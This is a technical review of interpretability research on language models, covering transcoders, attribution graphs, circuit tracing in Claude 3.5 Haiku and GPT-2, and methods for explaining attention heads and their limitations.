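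Researchers who have already seen the texts that activate a feature may notice only the connections that fit their first guess. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore tried to work out what nine features of GPT-2 small detect without looking at any such text. For one feature, they used its circuit to trace the activation to a semicolon, a year just before it, a surname before the year, and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature detects semicolons in citations with several references. When they then looked at the text, it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

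In larger dictionaries, the weights alone can mislead. *Circuit Tracing* reports that, with millions of features sharing the residual stream, nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. In an 18-layer model that Anthropic used for research, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games had no clear relation to games. The researchers therefore scaled each weight $V_{ij}$ by how strongly the two features are active together:

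$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a collection of texts. A weight of 5 between features that never coincide becomes 0. Many more of the top connections were interpretable after this correction, but the corrected values depend on the texts as well as the weights. They also gave prominence to some connections whose original weights were extremely small.

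### The greater-than task

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied a task from the ACDC experiments, in which GPT-2 small should complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had earlier traced much of this behaviour to MLP block 10 and examined its neurons. Using transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues identified the same block and found that head 9.1 brought in information about the starting year.

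Dunefsky and colleagues then ran all 100 prompts of this form, with starting years from 1700 to 1799, and examined the features in block 10 whose activations varied the most. Each of the top three responds to starting years in a certain range, raises the logits of later years and lowers those of earlier ones. This suggests that the block could approximate the comparison by combining features that each cover part of the century.

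To compare this description with one based on neurons, they kept only the most variable units in the block and ablated the rest. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, apparently because that feature raises the logits of all years about equally. The transcoder never fully matched the original block.

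Researchers at Goodfire later repeated the analysis with cross-layer transcoders, on a prompt with the year 1711. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the results in a joint report by five organisations on Neuronpedia. One feature was active only for years ending in a number close to 11, while others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. These results differ somewhat from the earlier account based on neurons. The joint report attributes the narrowness of some features to how sparse transcoders are rewarded in training, so these features may partly reflect the dictionary.

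### Building a replacement model

With a separate transcoder for each layer, circuits tend to contain long chains of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the Anthropic team found a path through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder can represent such a chain as one feature that writes to several layers. In an example graph for a capital-city analogy, using a cross-layer transcoder shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

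The features of layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ there, and the predicted output of the MLP block in layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku had an average error of about 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

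Replacing all MLP outputs with these predictions gives the replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes easy cases and the original's mistakes. Small errors in early layers can grow as later layers process them.

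For a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. It keeps attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values and adds an error term at every layer and position to correct any difference from the original model, so the two models' outputs match exactly. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the features compute the answer in the same way as the original model.

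The attribution graph describes this local model. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for instance, they treat three features for the word "digital" as a unit, because only the initial D matters for the acronym.

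### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their best-known example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised an association between Dallas, capitals and Austin, or it might first identify the state. According to the news summary *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the graph supports the second explanation because features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

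To test this, the researchers swapped the Texas features for California features. The answer changed to "Sacramento", according to *Paper of the Day*, a set of reading notes on the paper. A fixed association between Dallas and Austin would not explain this result, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. In a similar test on "the opposite of small is", the researchers replaced the values representing "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model answered "little" instead of "large".

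The prompt never mentions Texas, so the model had to supply this intermediate concept itself. Patching a head or block could show where the model processes a prompt about Dallas differently from one about Oakland, but would not by itself show that the difference is the state. Researchers have since also reproduced the case with neurons.

The swap shows that the state features can control the answer, but not that all the information passes through them. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes both a step through Texas features and direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin when Gemma-2-2B is given a similar prompt.

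Hanna and Mueller used features to find intermediate steps in how Llama 3.2 1B processes grammar. They studied sentence fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. They found features that mark the end of a clause or identify a token as a subject, and changing these features altered how the model continued the fragment.

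### Addition

*Circuit Tracing* finds that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along several parallel paths. One uses approximate magnitudes to reach a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, with a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 promoting answers that end in 5. Late in the model, these partial results combine to give 95.

The features that respond to a pair of digits work like entries in a lookup table. A simple argument explains why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature that reads the two numbers $a$ and $b$ directly receives a sum of separate contributions, $h(a,b) = p(a) + q(b)$, apart from a constant. Therefore

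$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no feature can, in one step, activate on every pair that sums to 5 and on no other pairs.

The researchers tested these paths by reversing the sign of the activations in a group of features. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left most of the magnitude path intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91. Both answers have the right tens digit and the wrong last digit, as expected from the graph, though the researchers warn against giving the exact numbers much weight.

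### How much influence passes through error terms

An error node has no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one can't be traced any further. *Circuit Tracing* measures this problem with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt's tokens.

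Errors accumulate along a path, so shorter paths help. If 80% of every node's input comes from features or tokens, only 64% of the influence avoids errors over two steps, and 41% over four. In one example graph, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer. Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the output began in errors that nobody can interpret.

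Pruning adds to the gap. For another prompt, the default pruning setting reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues concede that errors are often common enough to prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, but with diminishing returns. The joint report also describes fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 so that the complete replacement model would predict text more like the original. This made the predictions more similar but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. A more successful compromise was to let transcoders use more active features than ultimately wanted, then prune the excess from each graph.

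Marks and colleagues reported in an early version of their paper that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect when the SAEs were better. They suggest that a circuit's reliance on errors could measure a dictionary's quality.

### Whether the replacement computes like the original

The Anthropic team treats an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses and tests them by intervening on the original model. They ablated a feature and measured the effect on another. Across pairs of features, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

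A broader test made the same change in the local model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries made the errors in magnitude worse. The researchers suspect that this is because the local model keeps its normalisation scales fixed, while the original adjusts them.

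Some of the successful interventions are also weaker tests than they appear. *Circuit Tracing* held attention at its original values while changing features, so the experiments share the graph's main simplification. In the acronym experiment, it also chose the range of layers for each group of features that made the intervention suppress the answer most. These experiments can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the predicted direction, but the size of the effect depends partly on the choice of intervention.

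Merging features across layers can hide a mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from separate transcoders contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph omits this interaction. The Anthropic team acknowledges that if the original model works this way, the simpler graph misdescribes it.

Addition raises a related doubt. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas the attribution graphs contain lookup tables. The joint report warns that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into separate features, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. *Circuit Tracing* argues that the two accounts largely agree, since both combine approximate and exact information about a number. It adds that some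 important features, such as those for sums beginning with 95, don't fit the trigonometric description, but accepts that some of the less important periodic features may be artefacts.

### How many prompts give a readable graph

Anthropic's method yields a satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, an online summary of the method. The published case studies come from prompts where it worked, so they are a poor guide to how often it will work on a new one. Neuronpedia's users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report, but that number measures interest in the method rather than how often it works.

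Each graph covers a single prompt, so even a readable graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it might help to merge the graphs of many prompts or to train new kinds of replacement model that preserve the relations between inputs.

### A negative result in GPT-2 small

In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who signs as David reports that he tried and failed to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 small with Marks and colleagues' method. He argues that if a circuit explains a prediction, each node and edge should add to the explanation, starting with the features closest to the output. For each of five prompts, he looked at the most influential of these features and the tokens it promoted.

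| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

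By David's count, only the features for the closing bracket and for "question" correctly indicated the model's top prediction. He traced the strongest connections into each and found two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were the same in both cases, although the prompts have little in common. Individual features were often relevant, and ablating some had sensible effects, but the connections didn't explain why the model made its prediction.

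Five prompts are a small sample, and the model had low confidence on two of them. The test of the final feature is also too strict, because an answer can depend on a combination of features. A feature for people called Michael and one for basketball could together produce "Jordan", just as "Texas" and "say a capital" jointly lead to "Austin". The uninformative edges are harder to dismiss, but they don't contradict Marks and colleagues' main quantitative results, because SHIFT uses only a list of features and the faithfulness scores evaluate sets of nodes. Marks and colleagues present their circuits as interpretable causal graphs, but they concede that much of their evaluation is qualitative.

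David concludes that SAEs approximate the model too locally, and that explanatory circuits probably require dictionaries that span several layers. He cites Anthropic's account of addition as a success by his own standard. But Anthropic also used transcoders instead of SAEs, studied a more capable model and grouped features by hand, so its success doesn't show which change mattered. In the joint report's direct comparison on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally outperformed separate ones of similar total size, though not dramatically.

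## Studies that explain attention heads through features

Circuits of heads show where information moves, and attribution graphs show which features influence others, but neither explains why a head attends to one token rather than another. To explain this, researchers describe what a head reads and writes in terms of features, then change those features only where particular heads read them.

### Dictionaries for attention outputs

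Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers while keeping the link to individual heads. Each head produces a short vector $z$ before the matrix $W_O$ expands it. They concatenated these vectors across all heads in a layer, giving 12 × 64 = 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small, and trained one SAE on the result. A separate SAE for each head would have missed any feature that several heads produce together.

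Since every head has its own 64 coordinates, the direction $d_i$ of a feature splits into 12 slices. The relative length of a slice indicates how strongly head $k$ writes the feature:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If one head's slice has length 0.6, another's 0.2 and the other ten 0.02 each, the first head's share is 60%. This score depends only on the weights. On a particular prompt, the input to the feature's ReLU is a sum of one term per head plus a constant, so the terms show which heads activated the feature. With the attention weights held fixed, one can instead split the same sum by source token.

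The SAEs for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small had between 3 and 21 active features per token. Replacing a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction avoided 76% to 99% of the loss increase from zeroing the layer. Kissane and colleagues examined 30 features per layer and judged 80% interpretable. The SAE for the one layer they tried in Gemma-2B had 90 active features per token but did somewhat worse, with 66% of features judged interpretable and 75% of the loss increase avoided.

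Kissane and colleagues then examined the ten features with the largest share in each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. In only 14 heads were all ten closely related, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate depends on people judging whether features are related. They acknowledge that they may have missed monosemantic heads, because ten features can be too few to reveal a shared pattern and some of the ten may be flaws in the dictionary. In their abstract, they nevertheless give the share as "at least 90%".

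For one head, they confirmed the result without the SAE. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". They built a dataset for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 harmed the predictions most on both datasets.

Features also helped explain why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that look redundant. The top features of head 5.1 were mostly active where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, but those of head 5.5 did not show this pattern. On random repeated tokens, 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the token that induction would copy when one preceding token matched, and over 0.7 when more did. Head 5.5 put 0.7 of its attention there with a single match. When Kissane and colleagues took real text with longer matches and replaced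 the earlier of the matching tokens with a random one, the attention of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 kept an average of 0.43.

### The position signal in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues had shown that the IOI circuit passes on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they didn't know how it represents position. Kissane and colleagues ablated the features of layer 5's attention output one at a time, keeping the error term in place. Three features had a noticeable effect. All were active on repeated names, but they differed in whether the name had earlier come before or after "and". In the running prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the signal at the second "John" would therefore be that this name came after "and".

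The signal might instead have encoded the absolute position of the first "John", or its distance from the second. To rule these out, Kissane and colleagues patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, using values from prompts with different names, extra text at the beginning and extra text between the two mentions of the subject. Only the relation to "and" stayed the same. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of zeroing these outputs. It kept 43% when the replacement prompts differed from the originals only by using "alongside" instead of "and".

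These tests patch the whole output of a layer, so their results don't depend on the quality of the SAE. The SAE's features suggested a hypothesis that years of work on heads had not produced, and ordinary patching confirmed most of it. The 43% could reflect a smaller signal that doesn't depend on "and", or "alongside" partly playing the same role. Ge and colleagues also found features related to "and" in this task.

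### Why a head attends to a token

An SAE on attention outputs describes what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues address this with QK attributions, which expand attention scores into pairs of features. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using head loadings to find the heads that matter for a given connection.

The first case is the prompt about Aunt Sally, where Haiku has to complete the second "Aunt" with "Sally". At the first "Sally", one group of heads attends to the preceding "Aunt" because "first name" features at the query interact with features for titles that come before a name. These heads write to the residual stream that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", another group of heads responds to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. This is the two-step mechanism of an induction head, but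 it uses kinds of names instead of the exact tokens in the textbook version.

To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input to the QK circuits of selected heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The edit had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. Consistent with this, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the others.

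A variant of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", shows that one attention score can have several independent causes. "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after Mary" features at the key, and the aunt-or-uncle features interact with each other, but there is little interaction between the two pairs. Kamath and colleagues also found other interactions, including a general tendency of these heads to attend to names.

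In the multiple-choice case, Haiku must choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The older attribution graph linked the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer without showing how the model picked that option. QK attributions show that the heads responsible attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. These heads do this to some extent on any text, and features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthen the tendency. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, again only at the key side of these heads, and the model's choice shifted accordingly. How Haiku determines that 1945 is correct remains largely unknown, because the connections from the question run into error terms.

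In the third case, Haiku has to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Kamath and colleagues found that the features that lead to "Yes" and those that lead to "No" both receive their strongest inputs from much the same features on the word "banana", so the source features don't explain the difference. The two answers differ in which heads carry the information. "Concordance heads" attend from "yellow" to "banana", because the features on the two words interact positively in the heads' QK circuits, and their output signals that the property is plausible. With "red" in the question, "discordance heads" attend to "banana" instead, and their output signals that the statement doesn't fit. The study found no clear evidence that the model retrieves the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

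Adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature at the query input of these heads reversed their attention and changed the answer to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because several checks must succeed before the model answers "Yes". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In these equations, features for numbers five apart are active at "23" and interact with the features for "5" or "6".

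In the banana example, the head is the more informative unit, and features explain when each head becomes involved. Researchers can check part of this finding without a feature dictionary, because the eigenvalues of the QK matrix tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. However, the evidence consists of a few prompts on one model.

### Rules that hold across prompts

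QK attributions explain one attention score on one prompt. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for descriptions that cover many texts. They trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and described every output feature by pairs of input features, each made up of a query feature and a key feature. A pair promotes the output feature if the query feature makes the head attend to the key feature and the OV circuit turns that key feature into the output feature. For example, one feature in the first layer is active on "then" if "If" occurred earlier.

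Other pairs suppress the output feature. Suppose a head promotes "English" when a text mentions a Canadian city and later contains "speaks". If the text mentions Montreal, the head should attend to that word but not promote "English". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. According to their abstract, over a quarter of the features in the first layer have one. Someone who looks only at the texts that most activate a feature will miss these rules, because they apply where the feature is inactive. When promoting and suppressing pairs compete, the result can depend on how often each pattern occurs.

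About 100 promoting pairs were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers needed more and were harder to approximate. The test was easy because the rules only had to separate the 100 texts that activate a feature most strongly from 100 on which it is inactive. It didn't cover weak activations, where features are usually least clear.

### What a narrow task hides

Kamath and colleagues named heads after their role on a single prompt and don't expect those to be the heads' only roles. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to find out what heads do on ordinary text. The tool displays the texts on which a head attends most strongly and plots its queries, keys and outputs. For any pair of tokens, it also computes QK attributions and similar attributions for the OV circuit. It is available for all heads in Gemma 3 1B and some in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

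One head handles years, long words and line breaks, but before HeadVis, Anthropic's researchers knew it only as part of a circuit that measures the width of a line of text. From the feature attributions, it appeared to treat all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. Luger and colleagues then varied the year in a fixed sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff, which neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed. Finding it took a direct test, even though the head's three behaviours are cleanly separated.

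Luger and colleagues also returned to a head from the multiple-choice case. None of the texts on which it attends most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also works in sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogues, where it apparently does the same thing, attending to content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copying it. The features differ completely between these settings and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Their best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, though they lack a description precise enough to test.

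That possibility is relevant to the estimate for GPT-2 small. Someone who listed this head's features would see multiple-choice answers, sentiment and speakers, and would probably call the head polysemantic. Some of the 130 heads that Kissane and colleagues counted as having several tasks may be like this one.

A head in the middle layers seemed to follow no pattern on ordinary text. It attended between places and people, but from "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

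The head's query and key matrices produce this behavior. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the matrices are applied, that similarity falls to −0.47, while the similarity between a country and cities in other countries is close to zero. The head therefore avoids members of the same set and attends to whatever remains.

The rule is harder to recognise in real text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" of "a real laugh". Feature attributions revealed a Zambia feature on that "a". An earlier head had written it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Across replacements with the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. So the explanation partly carries over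 to real text, but Luger and colleagues can't account for many passages.

Other heads are easier to interpret. One appears to perform induction on rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". The head matches features for the vowel sound, and its OV circuit copies the line break as in ordinary induction.

### Learned substitutes for heads

In all these studies, as in the replacement model for circuit tracing, the original heads still move the information. Several groups have tried to replace the heads as well.

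| Method | What is trained | What it keeps from the original attention | Can it explain where attention goes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs | Features of the finished output | Everything | No |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features, and a mixture of heads for each | Attention patterns | No |
| Lorsa | Thousands of small heads per layer | Nothing | In principle, through its own QK circuits |
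| Complete replacement model | Lorsa for attention and transcoders for MLP blocks | Nothing | In principle, as for Lorsa |

In all four, the original model's weights stay fixed during training.

A multi-token transcoder reads features at one position and writes them at another. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, give each feature its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. The predicted output at position $i$ is, apart from constants,

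$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_j \Big(\sum_h \ell_{f,h}\, A^{h}_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

where $a_f(x_j)$ is the feature's activation at the source position $j$, $d_f$ is the direction it writes, and $\ell_{f,h}$ is the learned weight of head $h$. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two heads that give a token 0.9 and 0.5 of their attention. The feature's own attention on that token is then 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78.

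Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One, for example, attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. They describe the work as preliminary and compare versions of the transcoder, but give no overall score for interpretability or reconstruction. Kamath and colleagues later tried both multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs in attribution graphs. In both cases, errors accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the graph, so the team chose SAEs on the residual stream.

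Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) learns its attention patterns too. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train it to predict the output of an attention layer from the layer's input. Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

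Only the heads with the largest $z_i$ contribute at a given token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads of each layer, with 128 active per token. Each Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces.

Lorsa heads share QK circuits in groups of 64 or 128, so Pythia's 6,000 Lorsa heads per layer have only 96 different QK circuits. Sharing saves parameters while keeping each circuit at the full width of the original ones. Reconstruction became much worse when He and colleagues made the circuits narrower.

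He and colleagues compared Lorsa with attention SAEs of the same size in Pythia-160M, using a language model to score how well each unit could be explained. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa's errors correlate with those of the SAEs, which suggests that both methods fail on the same parts of the computation. Most units are inactive in both.

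When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for 62. However, in early attempts, He and colleagues did not find Lorsa heads that influence each other's queries or keys, the way previous token heads influence induction heads in GPT-2 small. Without such links, Lorsa can't yet reproduce the best-understood circuits of ordinary heads.

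OpenMOSS, He and colleagues' group at Fudan University, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can generate graphs from it for Qwen3-1.7B, with separate nodes for Lorsa heads and transcoder features. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* (2026) dates the release to April 2026 and lists Lorsa layers with about 16,000 heads, 64 of them active. The graph for Dallas and Austin now also contains attention nodes. Kamath and colleagues had trouble with accumulating errors, so the reconstruction error is the first thing to check in such a graph.

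*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the heads themselves by training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights become zero. The paper then fits cross-layer transcoders to the original and sparse models and compares ten attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of the attention behind each connection required, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse model. As with weight-sparse transformers, the simpler graphs explain only the retrained model.

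### One behaviour or hundreds of features

SAEs on attention outputs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction. The dictionary can therefore separate a head's behaviours when they write in different directions, and can represent an output once when several heads write it. However, this also splits copying across units, which Luger and colleagues object to.

Published dictionaries split induction into many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token is next by induction", each for a different token. The Lorsa heads that He and colleagues list for Pythia include separate ones for induction on "you", "ve", last names and abbreviations. To switch off induction, a researcher would have to find and ablate all of these units, and a circuit made of them would look far more complicated than the rule "copy what followed last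 time".

An alternative is to let each unit have as many directions as it needs. Jermyn and colleagues tried this before turning to multi-token transcoders. They trained a wide layer of ordinary heads to imitate an attention layer, with a penalty based on the product of the sizes of each head's QK and OV matrices. In theory, this penalty splits unrelated word associations into separate heads but leaves an induction head whole. Some of the resulting heads were interpretable, but the results remained messy, which the team attributed to difficulties in training.

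It is also unclear how many directions a unit should have. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by which heads they use, expecting many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying, but found a continuous range of sizes. Luger and colleagues hope that most attention behaviours need only two to six dimensions, which people can still interpret, but they concede that some may need nearly as many as a whole head has. For such a behaviour, a dictionary of single directions can list what a head copies without giving a compact account of how the head copies it.

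### Decomposing queries and keys without a dictionary

Another way to decompose a head's QK matrix is singular value decomposition, which Franco and Crovella used to trace signals between heads in a single forward pass. They considered only heads that put at least half of their attention on one token. They also traced only the terms that raise the attention score, although they observed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend.

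There was also no good reason to expect singular vectors to correspond to anything meaningful, since they are always perpendicular to each other and superposition implies that features are not. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied this with a small artificial model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained an attention head to respond when one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head's leading pair of singular vectors pointed along these two features, and the other 18 features had become perpendicular to them. This happens because overlap between features makes them harder for the model to reconstruct.

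They also prove a version of the result. If a head should attend only when feature $x_1$ is in the query and feature $y_1$ is in the key, training leads to a QK matrix with a single pair of singular vectors,

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the query and key features are distributed over the space. If they are spread evenly in all directions, the singular vectors match the two features exactly. Otherwise the match is approximate. In simulations with distributions about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

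Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested the theory indirectly. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular vectors should account for a head's attention to a token. In the heads that perform IOI in Pythia-160M, one to four were typically enough. The number fell during training, and the effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors, so it isn't a by-product of a few large singular values. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that each of those vectors is a feature, because when a head responds to more features than it has dimensions, some features have to share singular vectors.

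Jermyn and colleagues had less success with a related approach, in which they learned pairs of query and key directions and tried to rebuild attention patterns from them. With single directions, they couldn't match the original patterns well while keeping few pairs active, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. The two results are compatible, since Franco and colleagues examined selected heads at tokens known to matter for one task, whereas Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild whole patterns. But the weaker reconstruction suggests that a handful of directions won't explain most attention.

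*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) starts from a property that the researcher chooses. Suppose the question is whether a head matches words by category. One collects query and key vectors for pairs of tokens that share a category and for comparable pairs that don't, and subtracts the average products:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{T}\big]_{\text{match}} - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{T}\big]_{\text{no match}}$$

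Everything unrelated to the category should cancel, so the leading singular vectors of $\Delta C$ span the parts of the query and key spaces that represent it. The derivation ignores noise and assumes that the keys don't contain the information that the head copies. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* applies the method to large language models and finds such subspaces for semantic categories and for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which items in a text belong together. The method can then express an attention score as contributions from these subspaces.

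Unlike a dictionary, this method needs no large training run, and it doesn't have to split up a property that occupies several dimensions. But it can't discover a property that nobody thought to test. It would have missed, for example, the role of "and" in the IOI circuit until someone suggested it.

### Is there superposition across heads?

If a behaviour is spread over several heads, and each head also contributes to other behaviours, no single head is the right unit to study. Researchers have produced this situation in toy models, including one with five attention behaviours in two heads. They disagree about whether it occurs in real language models.

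Jermyn et al. reported "significant evidence" that attention behaviours extend across heads. When they restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features looked worse. They also trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers (the information heads read before attention moves it). It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, and they took this as a sign that behaviours extend across layers too. He et al. found that about 25% of Lorsa heads correspond to several of the original heads.

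Luger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier update, are more cautious. In May 2026 they wrote that they suspect superposition across heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would count a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are studied together. The heads that measure line width don't qualify, because each is interpretable on its own.

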